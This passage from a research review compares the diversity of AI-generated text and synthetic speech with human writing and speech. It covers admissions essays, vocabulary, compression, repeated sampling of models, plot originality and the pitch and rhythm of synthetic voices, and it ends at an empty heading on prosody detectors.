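A gap of 0.99 would give an AUROC of roughly 0.8 or more if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width. The gap is sizeable, but it ranged from 0.42 to 1.66 across the combinations of college and prompt. An essay's score also depends on the essays it is compared with, so scoring a single essay of unknown origin would require a reference set of essays on the same prompt.

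Missing context might explain some of this, since a personal essay draws on the writer's life and GPT-5-mini had none. But listing uses for a brick doesn't require a personal history, and the gap there was 1.23. Human lists of brick uses also scored 1.51 higher than a pool of one list from each of 66 models, so the gap wasn't limited to one model. Lists of uses for a fork that people wrote with GPT-4 were closer to unaided human lists, with a gap of 0.39.

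Moon, Johnson and colleagues tested whether the extra variety in human text is mostly bad writing by scoring each human answer on its distance from the generated ones. Essays further from the generated ones received higher creativity scores from an automatic evaluator trained on experts' ratings (0.33 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of distance), and their writers had slightly better admission-test scores and college grades. On the two shorter tasks, the more distant answers were about as good as the others or better.

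*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison that used 2,200 admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompt and settings didn't remove the difference.

Embeddings pick up style as well as ideas, so some of these gaps might reflect the jokes, anecdotes and rhetorical questions that people include. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested this on product ideas from people and from GPT-4. The researchers had all the ideas rewritten in one standard format, each with a short brand-style title. The gap in average similarity shrank to 0.154, 80% of its original size. Adjusting for word count reduced it only to 0.149. Most of the gap therefore came from the ideas, not their phrasing or length.

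### Why words can vary more while ideas vary less

Generated text often has a more varied vocabulary than human text. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared essays by 240 people with essays by four versions of ChatGPT, thirty from each, all answering a question from an English proficiency test about whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. The generated essays were more diverse on all six measures. One of these, the average share of distinct words in every run of 50 consecutive words, is nearly independent of length. If its scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, the reported test statistic implies an AUROC of about 0.96, so greater variety in a single essay's vocabulary would have identified machine writing very well in this experiment.

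Kendro and colleagues found that two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed more from the human writers than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The human essays did not differ significantly by the writer's education or by whether English was their first language. The earlier studies they review often found that older models wrote less diverse text than humans and newer models wrote more diverse text, so a rule fitted to one generation of models could fail on the next.

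A collection can also have a small vocabulary even when every text in it has a large one. Suppose each of ten human essays uses 120 different words, 60 that appear in all ten essays and 60 that appear in that essay alone. Together the ten essays use 60 + 10 × 60 = 660 different words. If each of ten machine essays uses 150 different words, 130 that appear in all ten and 20 that appear in that essay alone, together they use 130 + 10 × 20 = 330. This is half the human total, even though each machine essay uses more different words than each human essay.

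Real collections show signs that generated text is less varied. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that collections of human text had a larger vocabulary of words and phrases than generated ones. In its larger collections, the phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the generated text and 870 times in the human text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared original scientific passages with versions paraphrased by a language model. The human text tended to have the more diverse vocabulary, though not in every comparison.

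### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

The largest collections come from college applications. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The later essays used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay were closer in meaning and whole essays were more alike. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, which the analysis attributed to their more varied words.

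This comparison is between essays written before and after ChatGPT, and the later pool mixes human and AI-generated writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that essay quality rose most sharply after ChatGPT among international applicants and in the most recent years, when AI use was greatest. The change in diversity therefore depends on how many applicants used AI and which ones did, and it probably understates the difference between purely human and purely generated essays. Other changes over the same years could also have contributed, though an earlier version of the work, *Impersonal Statements*, which covered over 160,000 essays, ruled out trends already under way and effects of the pandemic.

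Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that AI use itself caused the change. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, students uploaded admissions essays they had written before 2022, then used AI either to revise them or to write new ones. Both methods increased the diversity of words but reduced the diversity of ideas, though the revised essays stayed more distinct from one another than the generated ones. This fits Xie and Xie's result for abstracts, where starting from a complete human draft preserved most of the diversity.

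In an experiment in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), stories that ChatGPT mainly wrote were less diverse than those that people mainly wrote with its help. Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) found that writers who could get story ideas from a language model produced stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026) reports Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 such studies, which found that AI assistance made people's work more alike overall. The effect was strongest when people were generating ideas, and it was small but significant in real-world data.

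### Personality, mood and style over several years

Software can also estimate an author's personality and mood from the wording of a text. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applied such estimates, along with measures of readability, to series of texts written over several years. Its main classification test used 412 human series and 1,236 generated ones, covering scientific abstracts, blogs and news. For each feature, the researchers computed the coefficient of variation, the year-to-year standard deviation divided by the mean.

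The human series varied significantly more on 70–80% of the features, although the prompts controlled for topic and length. Giving the models earlier texts as context didn't close the gap. A classifier that used these measures of variability reached an AUROC of 0.977.

That is the strongest support among these comparisons for reduced variance as a marker, but it applies to a writer's output over years, and a single essay has no year-to-year variation to measure. The estimates are also based on word choice, so a narrow range of inferred personality may only mean that the models kept a steady tone.

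### How text can be predictable and still compress badly

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, the machine text was more predictable to GPT-2 than the human text, but gzip compressed it less well. The two results look contradictory.

Both can be true because GPT-2 has learned English from a vast amount of text, whereas gzip starts every file with no information about the language. Gzip saves space by pointing back to strings that appeared earlier in the file and by giving short codes to common characters. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that compression captures much the same information as counting the word sequences that texts share.

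GPT-2 needs far fewer bits per character than gzip for both texts. The machine text's perplexity of 30.2 is about 4.9 bits per token, and the human text's 40.0 is about 5.3. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 1.2 bits per character for the machine text and 1.3 for the human text. The gzip ratios, 0.587 and 0.541 respectively, equal 4.7 and 4.3 bits per character. Much of what gzip has to store is ordinary English vocabulary and grammar, which GPT-2 largely predicts.

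The sentence "The committee reviewed the proposal, requested clarification and postponed its decision" would be fairly predictable to GPT-2 because every word is a likely choice in that setting, but gzip could compress it only a little because hardly any string repeats. In "I told him no, and I told him why, and then I told Zelda", the repeated "I told" helps gzip, while GPT-2 would give the name at the end a low probability. The paper offers a similar explanation, suggesting that language models pick likely continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do. In its samples, 76% of the verbs in a machine text were distinct, compared with 57% in a human text.

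Length may explain part of the difference. The human texts contained 61.6 verbs on average and the machine texts 50.2. A longer text repeats more of its verbs and gives gzip more earlier text to refer back to, so the human texts would look more repetitive even if both groups were written the same way. The paper reports no adjustment for length.

The sample was also small, at 200 texts. If half were human, the gap between the groups is about nine standard errors for compression and about four for perplexity, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem is that the sample may not be representative, since the collection it came from spans five genres and most of its machine text came from Bloomz, a model released in 2022. Perplexity also separated the two groups poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.67 by the same bell-curve calculation that gives 0.82 for compression.

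The compression result reversed with newer models and matched lengths. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) used a collection in which six systems from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families had continued the openings of human texts. They compared 1,000 of these continuations with 1,000 of the human originals, all 466 to 489 words long. The machine text compressed better on average, but the machine documents also varied more in how well they compressed, with a tail of very repetitive ones.

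The GPT models' vocabulary was comparatively diverse, but their text was still more compressible. Hadad and colleagues infer that the repetition was in the text's structure, not its word choice. After about 20 sentences, the machine texts kept becoming more compressible, while the human texts levelled off. The difference was weaker between short posts on Reddit, a forum, and Moltbook, a platform where AI agents post. Whether human or machine text compresses more with gzip therefore depends on the generator and the collection, and the size of the difference also depends on length.

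### Genre, prompt and author

Length is fairly easy to control for, but the mix of authors is harder, because studies typically compare text by hundreds or thousands of people with text from one model. A thousand essays by one person would also vary less than essays by a thousand people. The pool of 66 models partly addresses this problem, although those models may have learned from much the same text.

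*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) examined the grammar of 12 *New York Times* writers and several language models. The writers differed more from one another than from the models, and the models differed very little among themselves.

Geometry explains how this can happen. Suppose each author's style is a point, and the points scatter around a common centre at an average squared distance s. The average squared distance between two authors picked at random is 2s, but a text at the centre is only s from an author on average. Because the generated text is "averaged", as the paper puts it, it looks more typical of the group than another writer's text does. A single generated text can be within the human range in every respect, and the narrowness appears only across a collection of them.

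The choice of human group also affects the comparison. Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* describes a comparison of over 150,000 human admissions essays with over 25,000 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The generated essays used longer words, varied less in style and most resembled those of male applicants from privileged backgrounds. If the human group had contained only such applicants, the gap would probably have been smaller. *AI Homogenization and Human Variation* (2025) reports that which people the models write like depends on the measure. Moon, Johnson and colleagues used only essays by students who went on to enrol, which may understate the range among all applicants.

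Differences in genre and prompt also distort the comparison. A human collection that mixes reviews, recipes and blog posts will vary more than generated answers to one instruction, even if the model could write all three. Asking for an essay "in prose", as Kendro and colleagues did, affects the result too.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) has one of the better designs. It compares a model's texts with comparable human passages, then divides the average difference by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive passages of human writing. The result is the model's difference from human writing in units of ordinary human variation. Having the model continue a human opening, as in Hadad and colleagues' collection, also fixes the genre and topic and gives the model some of the author's context. But with only one continuation per opening, we can't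 tell whether the model would continue the passage in many different ways or write nearly the same thing every time.

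## Asking models the same question many times

To measure how much a model repeats itself, researchers send it the same prompt many times, in separate conversations, and compare the answers. Because the prompt is the same, the model's answers can differ only through the random draw of tokens. Fifty answers make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the average similarity of those pairs is the measure of repetition. Comparing answers from two different models measures how similar the models' writing is.

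### Fifty answers to each of 100 prompts

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They started with 37,426 short English requests, kept 26,070 that could have many good answers, and tested 100 of those. They asked three people whether each prompt was open-ended, and the majority said yes for 89% of the prompts. About 19% of the individual judgments gave a prompt fewer than three reasonable answers, so people would probably repeat each other on some prompts too.

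More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For the 25 strongest or largest models, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The share was lower across all the models, at 70%, because small models tended to give less similar answers. It was 20% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 88% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

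Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models, which come from the same developer, wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Rewording the request made little difference. In a test with 30 prompts and 42 models, the average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings of one request.

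A top-p of 0.9 still narrows the output, though Jiang and colleagues describe these settings as highly random. They also tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, dropping any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. This reduced near-identical answers, but they report that 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Neither setting is plain sampling, so the settings may account for part of the repetition.

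### What counts as a high similarity

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline than answers to unrelated prompts. They used answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, which have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. They measured this in two ways, both using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 prompts, they used software to group the answers by their embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. For 15 prompts, they had the language model Claude Fable 5 assign each answer a core idea, then compared answers with different ideas.

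Among these different-idea pairs, 32% had a similarity above 0.8 under the first method and 20% under the second, so a score that high doesn't establish that two answers share an idea. With Claude's labels, a random pair that shared an idea scored higher in only about 73% of comparisons with a random pair that didn't.

Some excess similarity remains under the stricter comparison. The 61% that Jiang and colleagues reported is 1.9 times the first figure and 3.1 times the second. These ratios are rough. Jiang and colleagues call the 61% a share of pairs, but their 79% is a share of whole sets of 50 answers, each judged by its average. If they counted the 61% the same way, the ratios compare sets with pairs. The stricter baseline could also hide some sameness, because its different-idea pairs come from models too, and any style that models share when answering a given prompt would raise it.

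Another of Jiang and colleagues' measurements has a similar problem. They pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a prompt, picked out the 50 most similar, and found that these came from about eight models on average. If each model wrote in its own distinct way, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the opposite extreme, in which the answers carry no trace of which model wrote them. A random draw of 50 would then miss any given model about 12.5% of the time, and so include about 25 × 0.875 ≈ 22 models. Eight is somewhat closer to one than to 22, but nobody has calculated how many of 25 independent and varied writers would be represented among the 50 most similar answers.

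### One dominant metaphor for time

The best-known example in Jiang and colleagues' paper is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They gave it to each of 25 models 50 times and plotted the embeddings of the answers in two dimensions. The answers formed two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics, including love, food and the Internet. A two-dimensional plot kept only 25% to 41% of the variance in the embeddings, so it could easily hide differences between answers. Three clustering methods applied to the embeddings found more than two groups for every topic, but the number ranged from 4 to 52 depending on the topic and the method, so it is a poor guide to how many ideas the answers contained.

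They then had Claude Fable 5 record the metaphors for time in each of the 750 answers about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other comparisons were rarer. The shares total more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. Among 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

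Most of the long tail came from 132 answers, all from five of the 15 models, that offered a list of metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river and 5.2% used the next most common metaphor. Two of those answers drawn at random would use the same metaphor about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the answers had formed two equal clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the two-cluster description is wrong, but on this prompt the answers are more concentrated than that description implies.

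The models' answers about time are also unusually repetitive. In samples of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but less than 25% of those about silence, food, hope, beauty or nature. Someone who looked only at their metaphors for nature would see much more variety.

Across all 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.81. This is close to what Jiang and colleagues found, so the newer models were not clearly less repetitive. Answers from different models were less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues' figures for the spread within each model and across the whole pool imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between models, which is below the range Jiang and colleagues reported. The two studies used different prompts and models, and some of the difference between models' answers may come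 from format, such as a habit of giving lists.

### Changing the prompt

Jiang and colleagues concluded that model developers need to address the problem in training, because min-p sampling had not solved it and users shouldn't have to. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other remedies, and that min-p may not increase diversity at all. Min-p showed no advantage over simpler methods in human ratings collected by the people who developed it.

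They also tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, such as asking for something original that avoids clichés. All five made the embeddings more diverse, both within each model and across the pool. The poet prompt, which had the largest effect, also cut the most common idea's share from 48% to 34% of the answers the labeller could classify.

It is less clear that the models had more ideas. The effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this could be due to chance. The share of answers that fit none of the common ideas rose from 20% to roughly 40%, but the labelling can't distinguish new ideas from odd variations. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality. By one measure, four of the five rewordings brought the models' average answers slightly closer together, so a model's answers can become more varied without becoming more distinct from those of other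 models.

### How alike are people's answers?

Neither study has a human baseline, which matters a great deal for the river metaphor because people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. The models may have collapsed onto one idea, or they may be choosing it about as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers to three prompts but didn't use them because they suspected that most were machine-written.

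*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes a small human baseline. Its 390 prompts, in 13 languages, came from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to help train chatbots, and each had about three human answers. Twenty-three openly available models answered every prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

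The table compares these figures with the earlier ones. All of them were computed with the same embedding model, but the prompts differ between studies, so small differences between rows from different studies mean little.

| Pair of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two people | 0.66 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
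| Same prompt, models' answers with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two models | 0.71–0.82 (means for pairs of models) | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two models | 0.75 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model twice | 0.81 (mean, metaphors only) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model twice | 0.86 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |

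The gap of 0.200 between one model and several people is the larger one, but it compares a single source with a group. People's answers vary partly because the people themselves differ, and one person can't give 50 independent answers to the same question because they remember their earlier answers. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. That is a fair point about the effect on culture, but it doesn't help identify machine writing.

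Comparing different models with different people is fairer for that purpose, and the gap there was 0.093. The models' answers were more alike than the human answers in 12 of the 13 languages, and the reverse was true in Basque. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. Each of the other eight pairs included at least one of two very small models whose writing in languages other than English often became incoherent.

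Length might explain part of the gap. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, and long answers to one question may cover more of the same ground. Davey and colleagues checked this by cutting every answer to 500 characters, and the gap between one model and several people barely changed. They did not repeat the check for different models, which is the fairer comparison. The cut also meant that only the openings of most model answers were compared with human answers that were mostly complete.

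The larger gap also appeared in all 13 languages with two other embedding models. It appeared again with a simple count of shared four-character strings, where the average overlap was 0.275 for one language model and 0.133 for people.

The models also repeated themselves more in the languages they handled better, which Davey and colleagues measured by how well each model translated from English. Better translation went with a larger gap between model and human similarity, though this doesn't show that one causes the other. Incoherent text can look diverse, which may partly explain why the smallest models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment seemed the least repetitive.

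About three human answers per prompt, over 390 prompts, are enough to estimate an average similarity but too few to show whether people's answers to a particular question also cluster around one idea. Testing that would take answers to the same prompt from perhaps 50 people working without AI help, and none of these researchers has such a collection.

### Plots that recur across stories

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) applied repeated sampling to fiction written by GPT-4 and Llama 3. It introduced the Sui Generis score, which is high when a plot element rarely appears in other stories that a model generates from the same starting point. Human stories scored significantly higher than generated ones in both collections tested, one of writing-prompt stories and one of Wikipedia plot summaries. Rewording the instructions changed the generated stories' scores very little.

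They also revealed a story to a model piece by piece and checked how often its continuations contained what came next. For generated stories, the match rate rose as the model received more of the plot. For human stories, the model only occasionally predicted even the opening part. The scores also moved differently within a story. In generated stories, an unusual event was more often followed immediately by a predictable one, while in human stories the score often rose and then stayed high.

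However, the score measures how far a story is from what a model would write, not how much human stories differ from one another. If every human writer had ended with the same twist, and no model ever produced it, each of those endings would count as highly original. *Echoes in AI* provides strong evidence that GPT-4 and Llama 3 reused plot elements, but weaker evidence about how varied people's plots are.

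### Why one text is not enough

A set of answers can be repetitive even when each answer seems original on its own. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which chatbots matched or beat people on individual creativity tasks but gave answers that were very similar to one another.

The metaphor for time shows how much the number of texts matters. Suppose a model chooses the river 85% of the time, and suppose half of all people would too, although nobody has measured this. The model is then only 0.85/0.5 = 1.7 times as likely as a person to produce a single river metaphor. A reader who started with even odds would put the chance of machine origin at 63%. If the reader instead had ten answers, all from the model or all from ten different people, and nine chose the river, the model would be about 36 times as likely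 as the people to produce that result.

In practice, a set usually contains both human and machine work. A teacher who receives 30 poems about time, 25 of them about rivers, might reasonably suspect that some students used a chatbot. But the repetition doesn't identify which students did, because those who thought of the river themselves would also be among the 25. The class might also have read the same river poem the week before.

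A reader with a single text can sometimes give a model the same prompt many times and check whether the text resembles the answers. The Sui Generis score works similarly, and Microsoft Research's *Echoes in GenAI generations* (2025) suggests that writers could use it to sound less like a chatbot. But the reader needs to know the prompt, or guess it well, and pick a model that behaves like the one that may have written the text. Even then, a close match only shows that the text is typical of that model, and a person could still have written it.

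## Measuring pitch and rhythm in synthetic speech

A single text gives little evidence of sameness, but one recording should be enough to detect a flat voice, since a few seconds of speech yield hundreds of pitch measurements. Some synthetic voices vary less in pitch and loudness than human ones. But the amount of variation in human pitch differs so much between speakers and moods that a flat recording is weak evidence of a machine, and a detector based on pitch performed poorly on speech from newer systems.

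### How researchers measure a voice

Software estimates F0 by cutting the recording into short frames and finding the time shift at which the sound wave in each frame best matches itself. If the wave repeats every 5 milliseconds, F0 is 200 Hz. Sounds such as "s" have no F0 because they don't make the vocal folds vibrate. The software sometimes reports double or half the true value.

Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, guarded against such errors by searching for pitch only between 75 and 500 Hz and discarding the lowest and highest tenth of each speaker's values. They then computed the standard deviation of the remaining values for almost 3,900 hours of English conversation between pairs of people. The median was 20.8 Hz, and the middle half of the recordings fell between 13.8 and 30.1 Hz. These figures are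 not directly comparable with those from studies that keep every value. If pitch values follow a bell curve, discarding the extremes shrinks the standard deviation by about a third, so the median would otherwise be about 31 Hz.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons of pitch variation. The median standard deviation was 27.8 Hz for voices that software labelled female and 15.0 Hz for those it labelled male. But female voices are also higher, and the two figures are 14% and 12% of each group's typical pitch. Many researchers therefore convert pitch to semitones, using 12 log₂(f/f̄), where f̄ is a reference such as the speaker's median, so that a given musical interval counts equally in high and low voices.

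To measure timing, Hallur and colleagues count the words in a stretch of speech and add up the gaps of at least 0.2 seconds between them. If someone speaks 88 words in 30 seconds and pauses for 7.7 of those seconds, the speech rate is 176 words per minute, pauses take up 26% of the time, and the rate without pauses is 237 words per minute. These values are close to the medians in the conversations. Loudness is measured in decibels, often on the LUFS scale, which is adjusted for human hearing. Average loudness depends on the microphone and how far away it is, so the useful measure is how much loudness varies within a recording.

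### Smoothing in older systems

Unit selection, an older method, built sentences by joining snippets of recorded speech, and its typical flaw was a sudden jump in pitch at the joins. Statistical synthesis instead used hidden Markov models to generate the path of each sound feature over time, but these paths were too smooth, and the speech sounded muffled.

*Ensemble prosody prediction for expressive speech synthesis* (2023) describes a correction that Tomoki Toda and Keiichi Tokuda proposed in 2007. They computed the variance of each feature over a whole utterance, called the global variance, and added a term to the generation step that penalised paths with too little of it. A path with half the natural movement has a quarter of the natural global variance, so the measure responds strongly to smoothing. The correction made the speech sound more natural.

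The problem came back in neural systems that generate a whole sentence at once instead of moment by moment. These systems first produce a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. Early ones were trained to minimise squared error, which favours the mean, or absolute error, which favours the median and blurs the result in much the same way.

*Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2022) measured blur in spectrograms with a filter that responds to sharp changes between neighbouring points. Lower variation in the filter's output means more blur. The variation was 0.367 for real speech and 0.072 for a system trained to minimise absolute error. A system that generated the spectrogram moment by moment scored 0.186. FastSpeech 2, which first predicts pitch, duration and energy and then uses them to generate the spectrogram,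 scored 0.184, about half the value for real speech.

Listeners barely noticed the missing half, rating FastSpeech 2 at 3.83 out of 5 and real spectrograms at 3.90 when the same software turned both into sound. That gap is smaller than the margins of error. The blurriest system scored 3.64.

More variance doesn't always sound better, either. *Ensemble prosody prediction* gave 30 listeners two versions of each sentence, from two prosody predictors. Choosing the version with the greater predicted pitch variance matched listeners' preferences significantly more often than always using the slightly preferred predictor. Choosing the version with the greater global variance in its spectrum did significantly worse. Pitch variance and spectral variance can therefore relate to listeners' preferences in opposite ways within a single system.

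### Recent voices and human speakers

*Improving French Synthetic Speech Quality via SSML Prosody Control* (Ould Ouali, Sani and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest recent report of a narrow pitch range in synthetic speech. It compares 14 hours of French podcasts by 14 speakers with the same transcripts read by Henri, a Microsoft voice. Its plots show the human speakers covering a wider range of pitch and loudness, but it gives no figures for the difference. The speakers' average pitches also spread widely while the synthetic versions cluster together, as expected when one male voice read everything and 42% of the speakers were women. The researchers chose Henri partly for its neutral prosody, so it can't represent synthetic voices in general.

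They then used the human recordings to adjust Henri's pitch, speed, loudness and pauses. Ratings rose from 3.20 to 3.87 out of 5, and 15 of 18 listeners preferred the adjusted version more than half of the time. But half of the pitch changes were no larger than 2%, so much of the improvement may have come from the pauses and loudness.

In *Toward Objective and Interpretable Prosody Evaluation in Text-to-Speech*, Chan and Kuang (2025) compared the February 2025 versions of five synthetic voices with five people reading the same chapter of Jane Austen's *Emma*. The study measured the duration, pitch, loudness and three aspects of voice quality of every word. The human readers did better on all 18 comparisons. Listeners judged the best synthetic voice, from OpenAI, to be human 62.5% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% for the human readers.

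The result is weak evidence about flatness, though, because Chan and Kuang rescaled the measurements within each sentence to a common spread. A voice with half the normal pitch movement would score the same as a normal one if its pitch rose and fell on the same words. Their pitch results show that synthetic voices often stress different words from people. On a scale from 0 to 1 for placing pitch peaks where most readers did, the OpenAI voice scored 0.31 and Amazon's Polly scored 0.42, although listeners rated Polly the least natural.

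How much a synthetic voice varies in pitch also depends on the instructions it is given. Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, used one voice from the Qwen3-TTS model to generate 100 versions of each of 24 sentences in each of eight speaking styles. The standard deviation of pitch averaged 39.7 Hz with instructions for lively pitch and 35.0 Hz with instructions for flat pitch. Within each group, it varied by about 16 Hz from version to version, far more than the 4.7 Hz difference between the groups. If both groups are normally distributed, a lively version would have a higher standard deviation of pitch than a flat one only 58% of the time.

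Li and colleagues used a higher sampling temperature for the lively versions, so their figures don't separate the effect of temperature from that of the instructions. The flat versions were also not especially flat. Discarding extreme values as Hallur and colleagues did would reduce their 35.0 Hz to roughly 23 Hz, which is above the median for people in conversation but below the median for female voices. When Li and colleagues picked versions that differed greatly in pitch movement, 66 listeners did not rate the flat ones significantly less natural.

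### Why one threshold misleads

People's pitch tends to vary more when they are agitated. Hallur and colleagues used software to estimate each speaker's arousal, on a scale from calm to agitated, and found that it correlated at 0.54 with the standard deviation of pitch. The median standard deviation also differed by setting. It was 25.5 Hz in scenes improvised by trained actors and 19.1 Hz in conversations between untrained participants.

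Hallur and colleagues then tested a simple rule on people whose recordings were not used to set it. The rule flags any recording outside the middle 90% of human values, so it should flag 10% of human recordings. With one range for everybody, it flagged 21% of the calmest sixth of recordings and 16% of the most agitated sixth. With a separate range for each level of arousal, both figures fell to about 10%. The correlation implies that most of the flagged calm recordings were flagged for being too flat. If so, a rule meant to catch the flattest 5% of voices would wrongly flag about a fifth of calm speakers.

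Adjusting for mood can hide the flatness of a synthetic voice, because the software estimates arousal from the voice itself. It would probably label a flat voice as calm and compare it with calm people, among whom the voice would seem normal.

### The gap that speech recognisers reveal

Speech recognisers offer an indirect test of variety in synthetic speech. A recogniser trained only on a narrow range of speech should perform badly on real speech, even if each synthetic recording sounds natural. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2024), in *Beyond Oversmoothing*, trained one recogniser on synthetic speech and another on real speech, tested both on real speech, and divided the first one's word error rate by the second's. A ratio of 1 would mean synthetic speech was as useful for training as real speech.

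The researchers compared a speech generator trained on squared error with a diffusion model, which can produce many different readings of a sentence. They trained a speech recogniser on each generator's output and divided its word error rate by that of a recogniser trained on real speech, so a lower ratio is better. With 100 hours of training speech, the squared-error model did much better, with ratios of 3.6 to 3.9 against 7.4 to 8.3 for the diffusion model. But from 250 hours onwards its ratio stayed between about 2.4 and 2.7, however much speech or however many speakers they added. The diffusion model's ratio fell to 1.46 at 2,500 hours, with word error rates of 14.2% for the recogniser trained on its output and 9.7% for the one trained on real speech.

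This pattern fits the theory, since more data doesn't make an average reading any less flat. The researchers' fitted curves imply that, after the early gains, doubling the data lowers the ratio by about 4% for diffusion and less than 1% for squared error. Even the diffusion model would need at least a million hours of data to match real speech.

Mispronunciations and audio flaws also raise the ratio, so it doesn't measure variety alone. Minixhofer and colleagues generated the diffusion speech with strong classifier-free guidance, which tends to make output less varied, so part of the remaining gap may come from that setting.

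To find what synthetic speech lacks, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and brought them closer to the originals one property at a time. They ran speech recognisers on the originals and the copies, then measured how many real recordings each synthetic set was worth. A set worth 50 estimates the recognisers' true error rate about as well as 50 real recordings drawn at random.

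A stock voice from the XTTS system was worth 9 recordings. Choosing the stock voice closest to the speaker's median pitch lowered this to 5. Adding the background noise and sound of the original recording to the stock voice raised it to 45, because the clean synthetic speech had been too easy to recognise. Cloning the speaker's voice instead gave 32. The best combination, a Chatterbox clone with the original recording conditions added, was worth 122 recordings with six recognisers and 70 with 19. The 507 real recordings were worth 251 with six recognisers and 309 with 19.

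Cloning also improved agreement between real and synthetic speech on which sentences were hard to recognise. With Chatterbox, the correlation between recognisers' errors on the real and synthetic versions rose from 0.41 to 0.55. On a second Turkish collection, it rose from 0.31 to 0.50.

None of this shows that flat intonation causes the gap. The pitch step matched how high a speaker's voice was, but not how much its pitch varied. The gap on individual sentences was unrelated to the real speaker's speed or share of pauses. Much of the stock voice's shortfall came from missing noise. A second synthetic rendering of the same sentences in the same cloned voices agreed with the first at only 0.69, so the synthetic voices did not read each sentence in one fixed way.

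### Synthetic speech that widened a training set

Synthetic speech can also add variety. In *Learning from Real Stuttering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted two speech generators, CosyVoice2 and MaskGCT, to produce Mandarin stuttering, with control over where each repetition, block or prolonged sound occurs. Adding their output to real stuttered recordings raised the training set's Vendi Score by 7.4% and 3.7%, respectively. All ten recognisers made fewer errors on real stuttered speech after training with the added CosyVoice2 speech than after training on the real recordings alone, and seven did with the MaskGCT speech. Lu and colleagues checked two recognisers to see whether the extra quantity explained the improvement, and it didn't, since both did worse after training on two copies of the real recordings than on the mixture.

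Adding any speech unlike the existing recordings can raise the Vendi Score, so a more diverse mixture doesn't mean that the synthetic speech was as diverse as the real speech. The CosyVoice2 speech raised the score more and was also further from real speech. Recognisers trained only on synthetic stuttering did worse than those trained on real stuttering in 19 of 20 comparisons and tied in the other.

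### Detectors that listen for prosody

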